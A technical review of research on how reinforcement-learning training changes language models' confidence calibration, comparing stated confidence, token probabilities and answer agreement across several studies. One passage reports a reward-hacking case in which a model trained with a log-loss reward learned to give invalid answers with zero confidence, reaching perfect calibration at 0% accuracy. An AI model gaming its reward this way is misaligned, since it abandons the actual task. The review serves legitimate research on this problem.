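Ma and colleagues compared two measures of a model's confidence before and after training, one taken from token probabilities and the other a number the model wrote after its answer. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode switched off, on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, and tested it on MATH-500 and four smaller sets of contest problems. They did not ask for the written number in the GRPO training prompts.

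The table shows averages over the five benchmarks, with accuracy in percent.

| Confidence | Checkpoint | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before GRPO | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | After GRPO | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated | Before GRPO | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated | After GRPO | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

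Training improved ECE for both token probability and stated confidence, but worsened AUROC for both. PCE, which counts only overconfident bins, worsened for token probability and improved for stated confidence. A paper that reported only one of these six comparisons could conclude that the same training run either helped or hurt, depending on which one it reported.

For stated confidence, ECE and PCE fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Accuracy rose by 11 points and mean stated confidence by about 5, from about 88% before training to 93% afterwards, so the model became less overconfident on average. The confidence figures are inferred from the relation between ECE, PCE and the signed gap.

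The evidence that ranking got worse is stronger. The AUROC of stated confidence fell on all five benchmarks. On MATH-500, by far the largest, it fell from 0.566 to 0.475, so stated confidence no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of token probability declined less, falling on four benchmarks and rising on AMC 2023, and token probability remained far more informative than stated confidence.

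This loss of ranking ability may be specific to mathematics. Ma and colleagues also trained and tested the model on programming problems, where AUROC rose on all three benchmarks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. They don't specify which kind of confidence they used, so these results can't be matched with either half of the table.

### Inconsistencies in the token-probability results

After GRPO, the PCE of token probability is higher than its ECE on every benchmark, by 0.05 to 0.135. This should be impossible under the paper's definitions, and the differences are too large to come from rounding. They could arise if the calculation divided by the number of answers in overconfident bins instead of by the total number of answers. PCE would then measure the average excess confidence in those bins, and it could rise while ECE fell. This is only a guess, because the paper does not describe such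 a calculation.

The rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362 is part of the paper's evidence that RLVR makes overconfidence worse. But if the ECE values are correct and PCE follows its printed definition, PCE after training can be at most 0.248, and overconfidence went down.

Ma and colleagues plot average confidence on AIME 2024 rising from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. They don't label it as token-probability or stated confidence, and it is inconsistent with their results for both. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. With a mean confidence of 0.98, the 42.5% accuracy in the token-probability results implies an ECE of at least 0.555, but the reported value is 0.370. The 40.0% accuracy in the stated-confidence results implies at least 0.58, but the reported value is 0.515. The starting values conflict with the table in the same way.

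The PCE values given with this plot also seem to be mislabeled. Ma and colleagues report the rise from 0.312 to 0.362 as an AIME 2024 result, but these numbers are token-probability averages across five benchmarks. The table lists 0.431 and 0.505 for AIME 2024 alone.

Two of the printed averages for token probability are also slightly wrong. The five benchmark results average to an AUROC of 0.776 before training, not 0.796, and an ECE of 0.263 after training, not 0.248. With these corrections, ECE and AUROC still fall, but AUROC falls by only 0.027.

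The tabulated results also fit poorly with the paper's definition of token confidence as the product of token probabilities over the whole response. The reported accuracy and ECE allow a mean confidence of at most about 0.85. Responses averaged about 1,300 tokens after GRPO, so a mean near that limit would require a typical token probability of about 0.9999. If the score is actually a per-token average, its ECE partly depends on the formula used to compute the score.

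The stated-confidence results after GRPO have none of these problems, so the experiment's most reliable finding is that the model's stated confidence became less useful for ranking its answers, while the gap between that confidence and accuracy shrank.

### A model that always states 100%

Damani and colleagues found a more extreme change in stated confidence. They trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with a variant of GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. The paragraphs included both facts needed for the answer in a third of the examples, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both facts present and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

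After training, confidence was measured in two ways on the same responses: the number the model stated and the average probability of the tokens in its answer. Accuracy is in percent.

| Confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other six: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before RLVR | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, after RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
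| Answer probability, after RLVR | 63.0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

After RLVR, the calibration scores for stated confidence match those of a model that always reports 100%. On HotpotQA, ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate of 0.37, and AUROC is exactly at chance. The same holds on each of the other datasets. ECE is 0.88 on SimpleQA, where the model is right 12.4% of the time, and 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, where it is right 90.8% of the time. Calibration looks terrible on SimpleQA and good on CommonsenseQA only because the questions differ in difficulty.

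The starting model was already very overconfident. Its mean stated confidence could be at most its accuracy plus ECE, or about 93%, on both HotpotQA and the other datasets. Training raised mean stated confidence by about 7 points, to nearly 100%, on both. ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy also rose by 23 points, but ECE rose on the other datasets because accuracy hardly changed.

Some of that increase may come from a difference in how the researchers asked the two models for their confidence. They prompted the starting model to include a confidence number in its response. The RLVR model had not learned this format, so after its answer they added the beginning of a sentence about its confidence and let it fill in a number from 0 to 100. They did the same for the starting model only if its response contained no usable number.

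The same RLVR model gave lower confidence when the prompt told it to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number. With this prompt, ECE was 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on the six other datasets, about the same as the starting model's 0.40 on those six. The constant 100% therefore depends partly on the prompt, although the model was badly overconfident under both prompts.

The rise in ECE on other datasets was also smaller in two more models. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE on these datasets was 0.48 before and after RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.28 to 0.29, and AUROC rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.62. Unlike the original Qwen2.5-7B, both models had already gone through post-training, which may have left less room for change. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be self-consistent, cites Damani and colleagues for the general claim that calibration can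 degrade after reinforcement learning. The experiments support this claim, but the effect ranged from clear to negligible.

### Information left in the answer's probability

On HotpotQA, answer probability has almost the same ECE as stated confidence, but an AUROC of 0.72 instead of 0.50. Its average is also close to 100%, as expected when the reasoning has already determined the answer. But it still varies slightly between answers and tends to be higher for correct ones. Stated confidence can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones because the model writes the same number every time.

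A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier was trained to predict from each response whether the answer was right. On the same questions, it ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly less well than answer probability did, with an AUROC of 0.66. Its percentages were closer to actual accuracy, though, with an ECE of 0.07 against 0.36 for answer probability.

Answer probability lost nearly all of its advantage over stated confidence when Damani and colleagues trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems instead. On mathematics, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.52 and stated confidence 0.47, and both had an ECE of 0.26. A classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78, so the responses still contained evidence of whether they were right, but the probability of the final answer did not reflect it.

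On the same benchmark, MATH-500, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.79 for the model trained on HotpotQA and 0.54 for the model trained on mathematics, so the type of question doesn't explain the difference. This may be because training on mathematics teaches a model to work out the whole solution before it writes the final answer, which leaves little uncertainty in the probabilities of the answer tokens. The HotpotQA model wrote much shorter responses and may often have answered before finishing the calculation. Damani and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also don't report answer probability for the starting model, so their results show how the two measures differ after RLVR but not how training changed answer probability.

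Damani and colleagues also checked whether stated confidence was consistent across repeated samples. If a model answers A in some samples and B in others, and only one can be right, its average confidence in A and its average confidence in B should add up to no more than 100%. If it states 100% each time, they add up to 200%. The RLVR model's sums were well above 100% on datasets it had not trained on. The variation among its answers was evidence of doubt that its stated confidence did not reflect.

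### Paying for calibrated statements

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to make the stated number part of the reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states $q = p$, and it is then

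$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

Suppose the best available answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. When the stated confidence matches the true probability $p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$. The model therefore gets more reward for the answer most likely to be right than for a deliberately bad answer with correctly reported low confidence.

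Not every scoring rule has this second property. With log loss instead of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right receives an average reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 receives 0. To test whether a model would exploit this, the researchers gave it a five-option guessing game in which it often had little evidence. Under log loss, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which resulted in a perfect ECE of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0%. With the Brier score, accuracy was 34.4% and ECE was 0.02. The collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, where the model trained with log loss was right 59.5% of the time.

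With the standard RLCR reward, accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, almost the same as with RLVR. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for RLVR, and AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50. On the six other datasets, ECE was 0.21 and AUROC was 0.68. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the uncertainty analysis, ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09, which shows that most of the benefit came from the reward.

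On CommonsenseQA, one of the six datasets, the RLVR model, which always stated 100% confidence, had a better ECE than the RLCR model (0.09 against 0.30), the reverse of the average result. The RLCR model was right 91.3% of the time, so most of its calibration error must have come from underconfidence. Its AUROC was still much better, at 0.73 against 0.50 for the RLVR model.

Ma and colleagues tested RLCR on mathematics as a baseline for their own method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization). In RLCR, a single reward covers the whole response, so a badly chosen confidence number also lowers the reward for the reasoning that led to the answer. DCPO gives the two parts separate rewards. The tokens of the reasoning and answer get the usual GRPO advantage for correctness. The tokens of the confidence number get an advantage based on

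$$R_c = -\,|q - t|, \qquad t = \lambda\,\bar z + (1-\lambda)\,z,$$

where $\bar z$ is the share of correct responses in the group and $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. If six out of eight responses are correct, the target $t$ is 0.875 for each correct response and 0.375 for each wrong one.

Using the absolute difference in this reward can reward overconfidence. Suppose the model cannot tell which of the eight responses are right and states the same confidence after all of them. The calibrated value would be the average of the targets, 0.75, but their median, 0.875, gives the smallest average absolute difference. The model would therefore earn the most by being overconfident by 12.5 points. Ma and colleagues prove that the best stated confidence equals accuracy, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, one for which the true probability is always the unique best report. The absolute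 difference is not such a rule, and squaring it would fix the problem.

DCPO nevertheless worked well in the paper's tests, averaging 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 for stated confidence across the five mathematics benchmarks. Using only each response's own correctness as the target gave an ECE of 0.138, and using only the group's accuracy gave 0.209.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues present DCPO as the solution to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. They treat the model's confidence on a question as an average over its possible responses, each with a fixed confidence. If the more confident responses are right more often, the model can lower its average confidence by producing them less often, but its accuracy then falls too. They conclude that, for an overconfident model, the update that improves calibration works against the update that improves accuracy.

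The proof leaves out half of the effect. The calibration objective compares confidence with the model's own accuracy, which training also changes, and an overconfident model becomes better calibrated when its accuracy rises. Write $c$ for mean confidence, $a$ for accuracy, $z$ for the correctness of a response and $\phi$ for its confidence. If the objective is to reduce $(c-a)^2$ and both quantities can change, the inner product that Ma and colleagues use to compare the two updates becomes

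$$2(c-a)\,\bigl(\text{Var}(z) - \text{Cov}(z,\phi)\bigr).$$

The updates would conflict if this value were negative, but it never is for an overconfident model, because $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1 and the covariance therefore cannot exceed the variance. For example, if accuracy is 0.6 and mean confidence is 0.95 on right responses and 0.85 on wrong ones, the variance is 0.24 and the covariance is only 0.024. The conflict exists only if the accuracy target is held fixed, as in the proof. This also resolves the apparent contradiction with Damani and colleagues' proof that the RLCR reward favors both aims.

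The experimental evidence for a trade-off is mixed too. RLCR's average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for GRPO when the prompt did not ask for a confidence number. Adding that request lowered the GRPO model's accuracy to 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR's with the same request. In that comparison, RLCR was ahead on MATH-500 and both AMC sets and behind on the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each. On programming problems, RLCR's accuracy was between 1 and 5 points lower than GRPO's.

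Separating the rewards may still help in practice because it removes a source of noise. When Ma and colleagues trained DCPO without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. But RLCR does not separate the rewards either, and its ECE was 0.139, so the lack of separation can't fully explain the 0.258.

The studies also differ on how varied the stated confidence values are after calibration training. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with RLCR used the whole range of values on HotpotQA, with many between 0.4 and 0.8. In Ma and colleagues' mathematics runs, RLCR pushed the values toward the extremes, and only DCPO produced a smooth spread. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that after either method the values concentrate on a few numbers, which right and wrong answers share. The first two results may differ because Damani and colleagues trained on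 factual questions with missing evidence, while Ma and colleagues trained on mathematics.

### The same answers under different prompts

In all of these experiments, training changes the model's answers along with its confidence. Kim and Kang (2026) avoided this problem in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They had five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer four question sets, which gave 20 combinations. For each question, the model gave a short guess and a probability that the guess was correct. They then computed the guess's token probability, changing only the text that preceded the guess and keeping the guess, its stated probability and its correctness label fixed.

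This is possible because a researcher can feed any text into a model and read the probability it assigns to a given continuation. In one version, the answer followed the question alone, and in another it followed the full prompt that had produced it, including the request for a probability. The token score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations.

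| Confidence in the same answers | Mean token score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than a token score read after the bare question, but worse than one obtained with the original prompt. Changing the prompt reversed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUROC, counting only reversals too large to be noise, and in 8 by ECE.

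The two token scores had nearly identical average ECE, but their errors were in opposite directions. After the bare question, the models assigned their answers low probabilities and were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, they were overconfident in all 20. The original prompt therefore usually gave the lower ECE on easier questions, where accuracy was above 50%, but never on harder ones, where accuracy was below 50%.

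Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time to see which mattered. Much of the improvement in ranking came from the instruction to give only a short guess. This makes sense because, after a bare question, a model may be about to answer in a full sentence, which gives a short answer a low probability even if the sentence would name the same person or place. Asking for a probability hardly changed the ranking, but it did raise the token score. A paper that describes its baseline only as "a prompt without a confidence request" therefore omits the most important detail, which is whether the prompt asked for only a short guess.

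Stated confidence also had weaknesses. When the researchers supplied answers for the model to rate, it gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence on average than plausible wrong answers from another model. On TriviaQA, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of as another accepted name raised confidence by 0.114.

Kim and Kang repeated the test on the base versions of the five models. Changing the prompt shifted the ECE comparison by about half as much, and the original prompt improved the token score's ranking in only 9 of the 20 combinations. They had to drop many base-model responses that did not follow the requested format, so the comparison is rough. Still, if further training makes a model more sensitive to instructions, that alone could change the token probabilities measured after a fixed prompt between two checkpoints.

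None of these models reasoned before answering. When a model does, its reasoning trace is also part of the text before the answer. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li and colleagues argue against treating calibration as one global property of a reasoning model, because it differs before, during and after reasoning, and confidence informs different decisions at each stage.

Papers can also use the same name for different measures. In an extra experiment, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses "token probability" for the probabilities of the digits in the stated confidence number, not of the answer. Its "self-consistency" score is the average confidence stated in the responses that reach the majority answer, not the share of responses that reach it. Both are versions of stated confidence, so comparing them with the stated number would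 not test whether different kinds of confidence agree.

Damani and colleagues' comparison after RLVR is fair by Kim and Kang's standard because both measures refer to the same answers, which the model had just written. The two measures in Ma and colleagues' table come from separate sets of responses, one with a request for confidence and one without, and the accuracies of the two sets differ by about 3 points. The change within each measure is still informative, but the prompt could explain part of the difference between the measures.

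## Whether calibrating one measure calibrates the others

RLCR and DCPO both train a model to state calibrated confidence, but their results cover only stated confidence and don't show what happens to the other measures. Take the model that gives one answer in six of ten samples and another in four, assigns its final letter a probability of 0.99, states 90% confidence and never declines to answer. A calibration reward could teach it to state 60% and change nothing else, leaving its token probability 39 points too high. But RLCR's reward applies to the whole response, so it could also change which answers the model gives and how often they agree. Finding out requires testing more than one measure, which few studies do.

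### Confidence values the model rarely states

Reinforcement learning can reward a stated confidence value only if the model writes that value during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* measured how narrow a range of values three models, from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 families, stated when each answered a set of mathematics problems ten times. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their values clustered on the same few high numbers whether the answer was right or wrong.

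Suppose that a response has a chance $p$ of being right, and that the model then states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Under the Brier score, that value earns an average reward of

$$u_i = -p(1-p) - (c_i - p)^2.$$

Training changes the model's score for that value in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average reward over all the values the model might state. The factor $\pi_i$ is the difficulty. If $p$ is 0.3 and the model states 0.95 on 98% of occasions and 0.30 on the other 2%, the upward push on 0.30 is about 0.008. If it stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 13 times as large. In a group of eight responses, the better value would appear at all only 15% of the time.

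This makes learning slow but still possible, because the push grows as the better value becomes more common. However, the runs ended too early. After RLCR training on Qwen3-8B, the three most common values still made up 68% of all stated confidences on mathematics benchmarks. Mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, although accuracy was 39.1 points lower.

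The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model writes 50 responses to each question, and the researchers replace the confidence stated in each response with a target. As in DCPO, the target is the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 responses that are right, and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The model gets many questions right either every time or never, so 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. To balance the training data, the researchers draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model then learns the confidence digits from all the drawn responses but the reasoning only from the right ones.

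The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks of other kinds, such as trivia and reading comprehension. All the models started from Qwen3-8B, and accuracy is in percent.

| Training | Math: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 64.2 | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
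| CalibSFT only | 58.5 | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3 | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The RLVR row also shows how a plain correctness reward affects stated confidence. The highest mean confidence consistent with the results rose by 2 points on mathematics and 3 points elsewhere. ECE fell on mathematics because accuracy rose by more than 2 points, and it rose elsewhere because accuracy dropped.

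Starting from CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five calibration methods in the study, including DCPO. The paper's explanation for the improvement is less certain. It argues that a narrow range of confidence values stops RLCR from learning to separate right answers from wrong ones, and AUROC stays flat in its plot of the training run. But on the mathematics benchmarks, RLCR without CalibSFT raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824, so the model learned to rank its answers better despite the narrow range.

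The benefit could also come from the extra training on good targets rather than from the wider range of values. The researchers trained another version without equal numbers of examples for each target, which in effect used about 3 different values instead of 30. Its ECE was slightly worse (0.164 against 0.142), but its Brier score and AUROC were slightly better. This comparison stops before reinforcement learning, where the wider range should matter.

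### Three versions of the stated number

The paper also reports that CalibSFT's benefit carries over to "token probability" and "self-consistency". Both are forms of stated confidence, so this does not show transfer to the probability of the answer or to agreement among samples. "Token probability" averages over the digits the model might write in its confidence number, and "self-consistency" averages the numbers stated in the responses that reach the majority answer. If all four responses gave the same answer and each stated 20%, "self-consistency" would be 0.2, while agreement among samples would be 1.0.

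On mathematics, adding CalibSFT to RLCR lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 for the written number, from 0.150 to 0.101 for the digit average, and from 0.176 to 0.097 for the average over matching responses. These similar reductions are unsurprising because all three measures summarize one distribution of stated numbers, but they show that the gain does not depend on which digit was sampled. It remains unknown whether CalibSFT changes answer probabilities or agreement.

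### Ties at the top of the scale

A calibrated confidence score can still be of little use for deciding which answers to accept. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) compared calibration methods by their coverage at 5% risk, which is the largest share of answers a user can accept, by setting a confidence cutoff, while keeping errors among the accepted answers to 5% or less. Training on mathematics with RLCR gave 0.8% coverage on mathematics benchmarks, and several other calibration rewards gave none.

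Tied confidence scores can produce such low figures. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states 99% confidence in 40 of its answers, 3 of which are wrong. The error rate among those 40 is 7.5%, and no cutoff can separate the 3 mistakes from the rest, so coverage may be zero. If the model had stated 98% for the 3 mistakes, the user could accept the other 37 answers. Coverage is therefore very sensitive to small differences at the top of the confidence scale, which have little effect on ECE.

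Rodriguez and Rohrbach attribute the problem to rewards that score each answer separately, which they argue push confidence toward 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Each single update does this, but if a model cannot tell which of its answers are right, some updates raise its confidence and others lower it. The average Brier reward is then highest when its confidence equals the true probability of being right, so something else about how training proceeds must also contribute to the extreme values.

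Their own method, CARE, pools answers to many questions and finds the cutoff $\tau$ that would give the most coverage at a chosen error rate. An answer with stated confidence $c$ then earns

$$\pm\,|c - \tau|^k,$$

where $k$ is a fixed exponent. The sign is positive for right answers above the cutoff and wrong answers below it, and negative otherwise. The researchers repeat this for several error rates and add a bonus for numbers that few other answers use.

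CARE raised coverage on mathematics to 42.4%. The average error rate over all possible cutoffs improved less, from 19.3% with RLCR to 12.5%. On other subjects it improved only from 38.7% to 37.7%, and accuracy was 3 points lower than with RLCR. The bonus can also conflict with calibration. On its own, it favors spreading confidence evenly over the scale, and a model that did so while being right 90% of the time would have an average confidence of 50%, making it underconfident by 40 points.

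Calibration Agentic RL, which Xuan and colleagues (2026) designed for agents that use tools, was one of the methods with zero coverage at 5% risk, but it ranked answers better than plain RLVR did in Rodriguez and Rohrbach's comparison. RLCR's reward runs from 0 to 1 for a right answer and from −1 to 0 for a wrong one, so both earn 0 when the stated confidence is 0. Calibration Agentic RL adds a margin between the two ranges.

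The method trains an agent's stated confidence. It does not test the probability of the agent's answer or the agreement among repeated runs of the same task. It also does not show whether the agent acts on its confidence, for example by searching again or asking for help when it states a low number. This last question may matter most for an agent, because a user often sees only the outcome.

### How GRPO's normalization distorts forecasts

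GRPO itself is one possible cause of extreme values. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast events with random outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the forecasts overconfident, and removing the division fixed this.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that an event happens with probability $p$, and that the forecasts in a group differ only slightly, with mean $q$ and standard deviation $s$. All the responses face the same outcome. If the event happens, the Brier reward rises with the forecast at a rate of $2(1-q)$. If it does not, the reward falls at a rate of $2q$. The average pull on the forecast is

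$$p \cdot 2(1-q) - (1-p)\cdot 2q = 2(p-q),$$

which is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. The standard deviation of the rewards, however, is about $2(1-q)s$ in the first case and $2qs$ in the second. Dividing by it makes both pulls equally strong, and the average becomes

$$\frac{p - (1-p)}{s} = \frac{2p-1}{s}.$$

This no longer depends on $q$. If an event has a 70% chance, the pull is upward even when the forecast is already 90%, because the event happens more often than not. If the event has a 30% chance, the pull is downward whatever the forecast.

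In question answering, the calculation applies directly only when every response in a group is right or every one is wrong, and groups usually contain both. When it does apply, the division gives small differences in stated confidence the same weight as large ones. This could explain some of the extreme values after calibration training, at least in methods that keep the division. The calculation covers only stated confidence and does not show what happens to the other measures.

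### Training with announced thresholds

Rewarding a model for calibrated stated confidence does not train its decision about whether to answer. In the ByteDance study *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train that decision directly. Each training prompt included a threshold $t$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Under a scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, a wrong answer lost $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" lost none. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with these rewards.

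The attempt failed, as the refusal rate hardly changed with the announced threshold in tests on AIME 2024 over the first 60 training steps. The model refused too often at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 1. Wrong answers became rarer as training went on, but the ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve at stricter thresholds. Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar failure in a smaller model, which learned to answer nearly everything or nearly nothing instead of deciding problem by problem. The ByteDance result shows that the training is difficult, but it comes from a short preliminary run tested on 30 problems and does not show that the training cannot work.

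Wu and colleagues then moved the threshold out of the prompt. The model states a confidence $q$ with every answer, and a simple rule outside the model withholds the answer if $q < t$. To find a reward for $q$, they rescaled the scoring rule so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a withheld one $2t-1$, and averaged over all thresholds. A right answer then earns

$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2,$$

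and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases equal $z - (q-z)^2$, which is exactly the reward in RLCR. Training a model to state calibrated confidence is therefore the same as grading it at every threshold at once, provided that something else applies the threshold.

The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, whose factual questions are far from the training data. PPO, the algorithm used for all three trained models in the table, also trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. The last row instead uses the critic's prediction at the end of a response as the confidence score.

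| Confidence | BeyondAIME: accuracy | SmoothECE | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | SmoothECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, starting model | 29.1 | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2 | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Stated, correctness reward | 36.1 | 0.560 | 0.786 | – | – | – |
| Stated, calibration reward | 39.5 | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8 | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7 | 0.061 | 0.881 | 3.1 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

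With the plain correctness reward, the highest mean confidence consistent with these results stayed at 92%, and it changed by less than 1 point on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Calibration error fell almost entirely because accuracy rose. AUROC rose on all three benchmarks, whereas Ma and colleagues found that it fell after GRPO. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not always reduce ranking ability, though the two studies used different algorithms and models.

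With the calibration reward, the 4-billion-parameter model ranked its answers on BeyondAIME better than GPT-5 did (0.902 against 0.706), although GPT-5 solved far more problems. The improvement partly carried over to SimpleQA, where the limit on mean confidence fell from 88% to 52%, still far above the model's 6% accuracy. Wu and colleagues compare its calibration error with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451, but Gemini answered 55% of the questions correctly.

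The paper presents these gains as behavioral calibration, but in the successful runs the model never decides whether to answer. The outside rule decides from the stated number, so a better number automatically improves abstention, as would a better confidence score of any other kind. A model that learned to state 40% might not itself decline under a threshold of 75%, since the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested followed such instructions poorly.

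### Confidence far from the training data

The critic learned to predict success on mathematics problems. It had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, 0.061, but its predictions were far too high on the factual questions in SimpleQA, where its error was 0.665. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning had a milder version of this problem, improving AUROC on mathematics but lowering it on other subjects from 0.657 to 0.612.

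Yax and colleagues (2026) report a related pattern for confidence trained by supervised learning, which tracked accuracy near the training data but elsewhere tracked how consistent the model's outputs were. Accuracy and consistency are easy to confuse because consistent answers are often right. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, and a confidence score that tracks consistency will then be high. A user can't detect these mistakes by drawing more samples or by checking that score.

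Reinforcement learning could add to this problem. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* found that after RLVR, samples often converged on a wrong answer to questions the starting model almost never solved. If training makes wrong answers more consistent, a score that tracks consistency will rise for those answers too. A test on questions similar to the training set wouldn't reveal this, because the score still tracks accuracy on such questions.

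### Rewarding agreement itself

Instead of training a model to report its uncertainty, Yu and colleagues change how often its answers agree. They call their method calibration with semantic reward. GRPO already draws a group of responses to each question, so the researchers can compare every response with the rest of its group. With $\hat a$ for the share of the other responses that give the same answer, and $z$ for correctness, the extra reward is

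$$z\,\hat a + (1-z)(1-\hat a).$$

A right response earns the fraction of the other responses that agree with it, and a wrong one earns the fraction that disagree. Suppose that five of eight responses are right, two share a wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. Each right response agrees with four of the other seven and earns 0.57. The two matching wrong responses earn 0.86 each, and the remaining one earns 1. By itself, this reward would favor the wrong responses in this example. Training with it alone reduced accuracy to about 3% within 2,000 examples. Adding the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer raises the right responses to 1.57, above the wrong ones.

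The weight on the extra reward rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At 1.2, if only one of eight responses is correct and the others all give different wrong answers, the correct response gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 1.2, so the update makes the correct response less likely.

The combined reward does not favor a calibrated level of agreement either. Suppose that a share $a$ of a large group gives an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, and that the remaining responses all give different wrong answers. With a weight of 1, a response with the shared answer earns on average

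$$p(1+a) + (1-p)(1-a) = 1 + a(2p-1),$$

while a one-off wrong answer earns 1. Repeating the shared answer pays only if $p$ is above one half. An answer with a 60% chance should therefore become more common until the model always gives it, and an answer with a 40% chance should become rarer until it almost disappears. This would separate likely answers from unlikely ones very well, but agreement would be 40 points too high for the first and about 40 points too low for the second. Questions with only two possible answers are worse, because wrong answers have nowhere to scatter. In the earlier 60/40 example, this reward, like a plain correctness reward, is highest when the model always answers A.

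The experiments used short training with a small penalty for drifting, and the results were much better than this limit would suggest. Averaged over the three models and four question sets, the semantic reward lowered the ECE of agreement to 0.116, compared with 0.211 before training and 0.216 after RLVR. It raised AUROC to 0.836, from 0.759 before training and 0.766 after RLVR. For the Qwen model on HotpotQA, accuracy stayed at 24% but the limit on mean confidence fell from 54% to 36%, evidently because the model had begun to give more varied answers to questions it got wrong. These gains came with some loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the Llama model was right 27% of the time, compared with 31% after RLVR.

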